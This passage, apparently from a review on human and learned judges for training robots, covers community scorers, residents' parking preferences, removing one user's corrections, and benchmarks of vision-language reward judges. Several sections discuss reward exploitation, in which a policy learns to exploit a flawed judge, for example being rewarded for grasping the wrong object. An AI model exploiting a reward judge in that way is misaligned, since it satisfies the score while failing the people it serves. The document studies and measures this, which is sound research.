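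Their evidence on drift comes from one lead, for the Kenyan vision impairment organisation, who re-rated some of the images six months later. The researchers measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, which the researchers call moderate, and most ratings that changed moved by one point. Kappa between the scorer and the same lead on new images was 0.24.

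When the researchers looked at examples whose ratings had changed, they often found that the lead had noticed something new the second time, such as a blindfold on a blind person or an implausible guide dog. They conclude that the lead's judgement had become finer and was not simply noisy. If that is right, the standard changed, and the scorer had learned the old one. Members also had no say in whether the stricter standard was an improvement. A handful of selected examples can't establish why the ratings changed, since the lead could also have missed these details the first time because of tiredness.

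The organisation could address several of these doubts by asking ten other members, chosen to include likely minorities, to each rate the same 30 images. These 300 ratings, as many as the lead gave, would show how often members disagree with the lead and whether the same people keep doing so. If they do, the organisation could discuss the disputed images again or decide that it needs two standards.

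### What could carry over to behaviour

Much of the procedure would work for robots with little change. An organisation of wheelchair users could collect recordings of human carers helping well, sort them by what matters to its members, and agree on reasons before anyone builds a robot. Its lead would still have to rate recordings of robots, because robots fail in ways that carers don't. The leads here similarly rated generated images as well as choosing photographs. Developers could supply clips from several policies of varying quality, so that the ratings cover both good and bad behaviour.

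It is unknown whether 300 ratings would be enough. A picture shows one moment, whereas a transfer from bed to chair happens over time and involves forces that cameras don't record. If the lead gave a two-minute recording one overall rating, the reward model would also have to infer which part the lead disliked.

The greater risk is reward exploitation. A policy would be trained to score well with the community scorer, whereas the image generators in the filtering test were not. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* lists building reward models as a possible use of such filters but tests only the filtering.

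The researchers also removed the most offensive images, such as sexualised pictures and malformed bodies, before the leads saw them. This spared the leads distress, but a known drawback is that the scorers may be unreliable on such images. When the scorers are used as a filter, a separate safety check can catch these images. A robot developer who spared raters every clip in which a robot hurts someone would have no labels for the behaviour that most needs a low score. The developer would then have to rely on fixed limits on force and speed to prevent that behaviour, or find raters who agree in advance to watch such clips.

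### People who will use the robot

Studies of embodied agents that involve the people affected have so far mostly asked for individual preferences. Shankar and colleagues recruited ten adults with paralysis from a registry of people with physical disabilities. The participants judged videos of a robot arm that a person was secretly steering. Each participant's comments became rules for that participant's robot alone, so nobody had to accept a group's standard.

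Participants could say anything, but the rules could change only the robot's speed, announcements and distance, which the researchers had picked in advance. For example, no setting would have let someone make the robot wait outside the kitchen until it was called.

At the end, the study sensibly had participants judge whether the settings suited them and occupational therapists judge whether the rules were safe. The therapists pointed out that the rules stayed fixed, although a user may want fewer announcements after getting used to the robot. A standard set by a lead can also become outdated as people's preferences change.

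All participants could speak or type in English and had finished high school. The researchers did not test people who rely on more limited communication aids. These people would find it hardest to object once the robot is moving, and the software might also misread their answers.

### People who live with the robot

In *Don't Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home*, Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues (2026) collected parking preferences from 84 employees of a technical company who had lived with Amazon's Astro, a small wheeled robot, for at least two weeks. Each participant marked good and bad parking areas on a floorplan of their own home, and the software treated unmarked areas as neutral. This gave 47,618 possible parking positions, of which participants had marked 42% as bad and 23% as good.

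A network learned to predict these marks from a map of the 3.2 metres square around each position. It estimates the probabilities $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ that a resident would call the spot bad, neutral or good, and combines them into a score:

$$\hat U=0\cdot c_1+\tfrac12\,c_2+1\cdot c_3$$

The researchers compared the network with an earlier method that only keeps the robot off likely walking paths. The network was clearly better at predicting residents' marks across whole homes and slightly better at choosing the best spot in each room. The two methods were about equally good at telling which rooms had any acceptable spot. Residents rejected some places where a person could easily get past the robot, including wide hallways, openings between rooms, and dead ends such as bathrooms. Their marks therefore added restrictions that a developer thinking only about obstruction would have left out.

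As with pooled comparisons, though, an even split between residents gets the same score as indifference, 0.5. The researchers predicted three separate categories partly to capture such splits, but the formula discards that information before the robot chooses. The participants did differ. One wanted the robot against a wall so that nobody would trip over it, while another liked to see it when people were around and didn't mind it in the middle of the room. Bryant and colleagues note that they can't tell from the maps alone whether such differences come from the people or from their homes.

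Residents know things that outside annotators don't. *Teaching a Robot Where to Park*, an earlier crowdsourcing study by Bryant, Etiene and colleagues, found that annotators who saw detailed 3D images judged parking spots notably differently from those who saw flat maps. People marking their own floorplan can fill in from memory what the map leaves out, such as the corner where a child plays.

But each floorplan came from one employee. A partner, a child or a visiting grandparent with a walking frame influenced the data only if the employee thought of them. People outside the home have even less say. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots*, a 2024 study with people who have mobility disabilities, reports that delivery robots can become obstacles on pavements. It also cites evidence that robots change the behaviour of passers-by who never chose to interact with them. A wheelchair user who has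 to back up for a delivery robot is not its customer or owner, so a company that recruits raters from its users will never ask her. Local disability organisations could appoint a lead for people like her, as the three organisations did for images.

### Removing one person's corrections

People who help train a robot should also be able to withdraw their influence. A resident may move out, withdraw consent, or turn out to have taught the robot something harmful. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested what it takes to undo one person's influence. In one simulated task, a robot made a delivery through one of two gaps in a wall. In the other, a three-jointed arm placed an object on a shelf. Scripted users with different preferences took turns correcting the robot, which trained directly on their corrections, without a reward model.

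The goal was to produce the robot that would exist if the person had never taken part. In simulation, the researchers could do this by rerunning everything without that person. An operator can't, because the other users would have to repeat weeks of corrections.

Some simulated users took over control completely whenever the robot did something they disliked. Deleting one such user's data and retraining on the rest in a single mixed batch did not produce the intended robot. In the delivery task, the result was 1.3 times as far from the goal as random variation in training would explain. Repeating the remaining sessions in their original order got as close to the goal as that variation allows. Order matters because the data the robot trains on last has more effect, and mixing the sessions together loses that order.

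Other users only nudged the robot. The recorded correction then blends the robot's action with the user's:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}}+\alpha\,a^{\text{user}}$$

Suppose a robot moves at 40 cm per second, and Ann teaches it to move at 80. Ben wants 20, and his nudges have a strength $\alpha$ of 0.3. The log records his correction as 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20, or 62. Without Ann's teaching, it would have been 34. Deleting Ann's data leaves Ben's 62 in place, so his data still reflects her preference. For nudges of roughly this strength, none of the methods that Pathak and Krishna tried recovered the robot that would have resulted without Ann's teaching. Even correcting the recorded actions with perfect knowledge of what Ben wanted was not enough, because Ann had also changed which situations he saw.

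An operator might stop accepting new corrections from the person and let the others keep teaching. In the delivery task, this left 15% of one user's habit in place after eight more rounds, although every remaining user opposed it. The habit persisted because the robot kept training on that user's old corrections. Deleting those corrections as well reduced the habit to about 2%.

The log of corrections was much less useful for assigning responsibility. It identified one clearly harmful user among three in 85% to 95% of runs. With six ordinary users, it ranked their influence on a behaviour no better than a count of each person's corrections. The log also contains the corrections of the person who wants to leave, so the operator has to delete the log and later copies of the policy once the removal is done.

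These results come from small networks and perfectly consistent scripted users, and the effects were not much larger than the random variation in training. Nobody has run the same test on a reward model fitted to several people's ratings. A Community Scorer is easier to rebuild because each community has its own, and training one took under three and a half hours on a single processor. But if the lead withdraws, no ratings remain to train a new one. If a member withdraws a photograph, deleting it may not be enough to remove its influence, because its description may already have been used to generate images whose ratings shaped the scorer.

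### Payment, consent and effort

Each organisation signed a contract that included financial support for three to four months of work. The researchers don't state the amount, so it's hard to judge whether it covered the real cost. Each organisation's lead organised consultations, gathered and described 400 photographs, and provided up to about 400 ratings, including those for the test images. The contracts also asked the organisations to release their finished datasets openly, which an organisation that needs the money may find hard to refuse.

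Asking for photographs to be released openly is a serious request when they show identifiable disabled people, some of them children. Choksi and colleagues describe people using image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content. The leads gave written consent to the research, and each organisation was responsible for obtaining consent for its photographs, including from guardians. Each organisation also controls who can download its collection and on what terms.

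To help with those terms, Choksi and colleagues interviewed each lead for about 90 minutes, ran a webinar on copyright and data governance, and gave the organisations clauses they could combine into a licence. The organisations could permit some uses, bar particular industries, and require safeguards and respectful portrayal. They still worried about who would notice a breach and enforce the licence. They also can't use a licence to retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. And an organisation may be unable to act for a member who wants their data erased, because European data protection law doesn't currently let a person transfer that right to a trustee.

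Each developer who asks a small community for help adds to its work. Many products could use the same photographs and agreed reasons, but ratings of one system's failures go out of date when that system changes. A developer should therefore pay for repeat ratings and further consultation from the start. If an organisation refuses to take part, the developer should accept that and not ask a less demanding crowd to speak for the same people.

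## Replacing raters with learned judges, and checking them

Many developers now get most of their judgements from a learned judge, a general vision-language or reward model that scores behaviour in place of a crowd or community of raters. They do this mainly because writing scores by hand and collecting fresh labels take more work with each new task a robot learns. Given a video and an instruction, a learned judge can, at least in principle, score a task nobody has labelled. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods.

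People still contribute at other points. They may have scored some of the recordings used to train the judge, developers may tune the judge's instructions to match people's choices, and people may test the finished agent.

### Gemini as task-setter and judge

In *SIMA 2*, DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) used a learned judge for one stage of training and programs or people elsewhere. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google's general model, that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and pressing keys, as a person would. The team first trained it to copy recorded human play, then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on tasks whose results a program can check.

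Each of these tasks consists of a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a checking program. Contractors explored the games from random moments and suggested most of the tasks. The team found more by running the checking programs over recordings of human play, finding where a player had completed a task, and starting the agent from a nearby moment. It also removed tasks that people couldn't finish in time. People's judgement enters at this stage through the choice of tasks and the design of the checks, although no rater scores the agent. Programs can rarely read a commercial game's internal state, so the team's automatic checks look for on-screen text, pixel colours or particular actions. Such a check can detect that the agent has gathered wood, but not that it got in another player's way.

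| Stage | Who sets the tasks | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Mostly contractors | A checking program |
| Self-improvement on a fixed list | People | Gemini |
| Full self-improvement | Gemini | Gemini |
| Human evaluation | The team | Five raters per video |

The SIMA 2 team wanted the agent to keep learning in new games without hand-written checks. In the full version of the training process, one Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that the agent can probably manage. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the video from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent finished the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts.

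People influence those scores through the wording of the rubric. The team had collected human judgements of whether the player in a recording succeeded and which of two recordings carried out the instruction better. It adjusted the rubric until Gemini's scores matched people's choices on a small set of pairs. Comparing pairs can't determine the pass mark, because adding 15 to every score would leave the order unchanged. The success ratings could help set it, but the team describes calibrating the rubric only on pairs.

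The team tried self-improvement in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never seen. The agent worked from a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks and putting out a campfire, and initially passed less than a quarter of them, with a pass being a score of 50 or more. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of practice. As with the Playhouse agent's rising reward, the same judge gave both the training scores and the final scores, so the improvement doesn't show whether the judge was accurate. ASKA also isn't among the six games in which human raters evaluated SIMA 2.

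Another test in ASKA depended less on the judge. Gemini chose the practice tasks, concentrating on skills with low scores, such as using the game's unfamiliar crafting menu. People then guided the trained agent with instructions through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Whether the agent built a shelter doesn't depend on Gemini's scoring, so this is better evidence of new skill.

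The team also used the process in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. Training in city scenes raised scores on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural scenes. The Gemini judge also produced these scores, so they have the same weakness.

Human raters had a larger role in testing SIMA 2 on the games it had trained on. Where no program could easily check a task, five people rated each video to improve precision, because raters don't always agree. A three-to-two split could also reflect a difference in the raters' preferences. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, on both human-rated and automatically scored tasks, so the improvement doesn't depend on one kind of test.

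### Comparisons that nobody made

SIMA 2's judge is a general model with a carefully worded prompt. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead trained a judge specifically for robots. They started with a four-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained it on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot.

Robometer scores every frame of a video for progress and for whether the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Training minimises the sum of the errors on these three predictions:

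$$\text{loss}=L_{\text{preference}}+L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}$$

For a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the target for progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$. The fourth of eight frames should therefore score 0.5, even if the robot spent the first three hesitating. This rule needs no rater, but it doesn't work for failures. A robot that drops a cup in the sixth frame has lost progress, and nobody has recorded how much. The model can still learn from the failed attempt through comparisons, which only require a label that it was worse than a successful one.

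The researchers call these comparisons preferences, but they constructed them from existing recordings and didn't ask people for new labels.

| Pair of videos | Which one counts as better | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration and a failed attempt at the same task | The demonstration | Only through existing labels of expert and failed recordings |
| Two attempts with different progress scores | The one with the higher score | Through any scores that people gave earlier |
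| Recordings of two different tasks | The one that matches the instruction | Only through the existing task descriptions |
| A recording and a partly rewound copy | The forward version | No one judges the pair |

Some of the progress scores come from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators in different laboratories judge robots' attempts at tasks. So when Robometer learns from two RoboArena recordings, their ranking can reflect a person's opinion. The rewound pairs are ranked only by a rule, which is imperfect because a rewound recording can look different from a real failure. For example, a recording of a robot picking up a cup, played backwards, shows it setting the cup down gently, but in a real failure the cup may fall to the floor.

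Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested the judge, Robometer, on 976 new recordings from three institutions, including three kinds of robot or hand that were absent from the training data. They measured how well its final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at a task. Trained on progress alone, Robometer had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.31. Adding constructed comparisons, but no failed recordings, raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.64 (0.66 in the paper's text). Ignoring ties, these figures mean it ordered 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. The best rival, RoboReward, reached 0.50. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so both its method and its larger dataset seem to help.

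The scores also helped train a physical robot arm. On one task, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% after at most 45 minutes of training with Robometer, compared with 55% using RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and ended at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the gap between 85% and 55% is six attempts.

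### Credit for spills and collisions

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that robot judges give too much credit because their training data contain too little bad behaviour. They tested three judges. ReWiND learned from successful recordings and rewound copies of them. GVL prompts a general model, here GPT-5, to score the frames of a video. Dopamine is a vision-language model trained further to predict progress.

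The human judgements came from RoboArena, whose evaluators score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues sorted the tasks into seven kinds, from picking up objects to using tools. For every pair of attempts at the same task with different human scores, they checked whether each judge's total scores put the two attempts in the same order as the human scores did.

The judges agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, 60% to about 65% for turning objects and pouring, and 52% to 62% for tool use. Guessing would give 50%.

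The judges missed mistakes in individual videos. In one, from the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three judges gave high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

The agreement figures are weaker evidence than these videos that the judges give too much credit, because a judge that scored good attempts too low would also order pairs wrongly. The researchers also added up each judge's scores over all frames, which can rank a failed attempt above a successful one even when every frame's score is right. Suppose a judge correctly scores two attempts of ten frames each. In the first, the robot reaches 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 progress in the first three frames, stays at 0.9 through the ninth, and falls to 0 in the tenth, for a total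 of 7.2. The second attempt rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 and succeeds, but its total is 5.5.

Tian and colleagues tested whether bad examples help by adding them to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of typical failures made little or no difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects. For harder tasks, the prompt also needed frame-by-frame scores of a failure. To get these, the researchers had GPT-5 score pairs of recordings ten times, kept the scores that ranked a pair the same way the human evaluator had, and used the worse recording's scores as an example. This improved accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use.

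The descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the test tasks, so the gains may be smaller on a task with no known failures. A control with successful videos would show whether the gains came from the examples of bad behaviour or just from more video of the same robot and camera view. Robometer's results support the general argument more directly, since adding failures to its training data helped it judge recordings from new settings.

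### A larger test with mixed results

A benchmark in Liang, Lin and colleagues' November 2026 survey gives a less pessimistic picture of the best judges. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost, and a program turned these marks into a score over time. The researchers compared 27 evaluators, some of which were the same model in a different size or queried in a different way.

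The best final scores worked well for choosing between whole attempts. Among 28 tasks with attempts of varying success, the attempt that the general model GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest was the most complete in 85% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. The 10% of attempts that Robometer scored highest were all fully completed, compared with 47% of a random selection.

They also examined 34 failed attempts in which the robot made the right motion without the required effect, or did not meet a condition such as putting an object in the right place. A judge was counted as giving false credit if its final score for such an attempt reached the median score for completed attempts at the same task. The table also shows how well judges detected losses of progress from one second to the next. Flora-Rewarder and the two versions of VLAC are robot reward models.

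| Judge | False credit for failures | Share of losses detected | Share of reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 6% | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 9% | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | 27% | 28% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% | 29% | 12% |

Not every learned judge gives failures too much credit, but none tracked lost progress reliably. Flora-Rewarder almost never accepted a failed attempt, yet most of the losses it reported hadn't happened. When a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf, five of nine judges took back the credit they had given, and two ended up giving higher scores than before.

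The benchmark also undermines a popular measure of quality, the correlation between a judge's scores and elapsed time in successful videos. Robometer scored 0.94 on this measure in its own paper's test on new recordings. Because progress and time rise together in a successful demonstration, a judge that ignores the video and reports only the elapsed time scores a perfect 1.

None of the judges could indicate that the camera had missed the important part. For 22 views with no evidence about the task, six of the seven general models reported progress between 55% and 99% of the time when comparing pairs of moments. The prompt forced them to choose between progress and loss, which explains part of this failure. Their scores for whole videos stayed nearly constant.

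These results are consistent with Tian and colleagues' concern about how robots carry out tasks. The benchmark measures whether the robot fulfilled the instruction, so a robot can earn full credit even if it handles an object roughly. Training also requires a more reliable judge than choosing the best of several finished attempts does, because a robot in training can learn to exploit flaws in the reward. A developer could reasonably use Robometer to filter recordings but not trust it as the only reward for a robot that works near people.

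### Whose opinions a judge carries

A judge that detects every spill could still favour some people's idea of good behaviour over others'. The clearest evidence comes from language models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models that score text. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from US opinion surveys. If $r(q,a)$ is the reward for answer $a$ to question $q$, the model's share of opinion for that answer is

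$$P(a\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{\sum_b e^{r(q,b)}}$$

where the sum covers all the answers. Elle compared these shares with the real answers of 60 demographic groups. An alignment of 1 means that the shares are identical, and 0 means that they are as far apart as possible.

Overall alignment with people depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, of chatbot conversations, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. This range is hard to interpret because doubling all of a model's rewards would change its shares without changing how it ranks the answers.

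The order of the groups is more informative. Groups that matched one model relatively well tended to match the others too, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Elle also tried prompts meant to steer the rewards towards a chosen group, and found no evidence that they removed the underlying bias.

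None of this shows that a robot judge prefers southern manners, because the models read only text and the questions covered subjects such as politics and personal relationships. But robot judges often start from general models, so developers should test them in a similar way. They could show a judge the same delivery at several speeds and distances, then compare its scores with the choices of different groups of clients. With a Community Scorer, they can at least compare its scores with those of the lead whose ratings it learned, which isn't possible with a general judge.

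### A crowd of language models

Using several models doesn't necessarily bring in more people's opinions. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses several language-model agents as simulated teachers for a robot and calls them crowdsourced. It combines their scores with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for pooling uncertain evidence.

The standard rule in that theory assumes the sources are independent. Suppose one agent gives the first clip 0.8 support and leaves 0.2 undecided. A second agent with the same answer raises the combined support to 0.96. If both agents are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes, the second answer adds little evidence and the support should stay close to 0.8.

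If a developer tells one agent to answer as a cautious client and another as an impatient one, the two will probably disagree about a robot's speed. That disagreement shows what the model associates with caution and impatience, but the developer hasn't asked any real clients. The developer also controls the result of any vote by choosing how many agents get each prompt. Seven impatient prompts and three cautious ones could produce a 70/30 split, and reversing the numbers could reverse the split, without any change in what clients want.

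Using models from different developers makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, as the similar group rankings in Elle's study suggest. To show that an agent represents a particular client, a developer would need to test whether it predicts that client's choices between new clips better than both a single shared judge and an agent that represents somebody else. PrefCLM also lets a real user's feedback refine the agents' judgements, and that user's own preferences enter through this feedback.

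### A final check by people

As with any learned reward, people who had no part in training or calibrating the judge should test the finished agent. RoboArena is a good model for doing this on physical robots. An evaluator chooses a task, writes an instruction and runs two policies on the same robot from similar starting positions. Software selects the policies at random and hides their identities. The evaluator scores both attempts, chooses the better one and briefly explains why. The project then combines the comparisons from all sites to rank the policies.

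In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues report more than 600 paired comparisons of seven policies, made by evaluators at seven academic institutions. Seven policies make 21 possible pairs, so an even split would give each pair about 29 comparisons. If one policy won 60% of those, its true win rate against the other could plausibly be from 42% to 78%. Ranking all the policies together narrows this range, because the two policies' results against the other five also count.

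Evaluators know what they meant by their own instructions, and because they choose the tasks, it is hard for developers to prepare for the test. But the evaluators work in robotics laboratories and all use the same type of robot arm. Their comparisons are good evidence of how capable a policy is, and much weaker evidence of whether a frightened client would want a robot running it at home.

The care company could use the same method by asking 30 clients who haven't labelled any training data to compare ten pairs of recordings each. Each pair would show the robot doing the same task from the same starting position before and after training with a learned judge, in random order. The company should choose some recordings at random to measure typical behaviour, and report separately on those the judge scored highest, where exploitation of the judge is most likely to appear.

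If 21 clients choose the new robot 80% of the time and the other nine choose it 20% of the time, it wins 62% of all comparisons. Reporting only that figure would hide the nine clients who mostly reject the robot. The company should decide before the test which groups to report, such as people who use wheelchairs or who fear fast movement, and recruit enough people for each. With nine people in a group, one unusual client can shift the result by about 9 percentage points.

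The 300 answers also contain less information than answers from 300 different people would. In this example, the split between the groups alone makes two answers from the same client correlate at about 0.32, so the 300 answers contain about as much information as 77 independent ones. The margin of error for the 62% is therefore about 11 points, twice what it would be if all 300 were treated as independent. Recruiting more clients would reduce it more than asking the same 30 for further comparisons.

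The company should start with recordings, because nobody can get hurt watching them, but they leave out the force of a grip and the sound of a robot approaching from behind. It should then run a trial in a few homes, with the robot moving slowly and a stop button within reach. It should record when people stop the robot, ask them why, and check after a few weeks whether they still choose to use it. Visitors and other residents should be able to object too.

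Whenever the company changes the judge, even if the change looks small, it should test the judge against people's existing choices again before training a robot on the new scores. In Liang, Lin and colleagues' benchmark, asking the same model to score a whole video instead of comparing two moments changed its accuracy measure by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new model version or a reworded prompt can therefore change how the judge rates.
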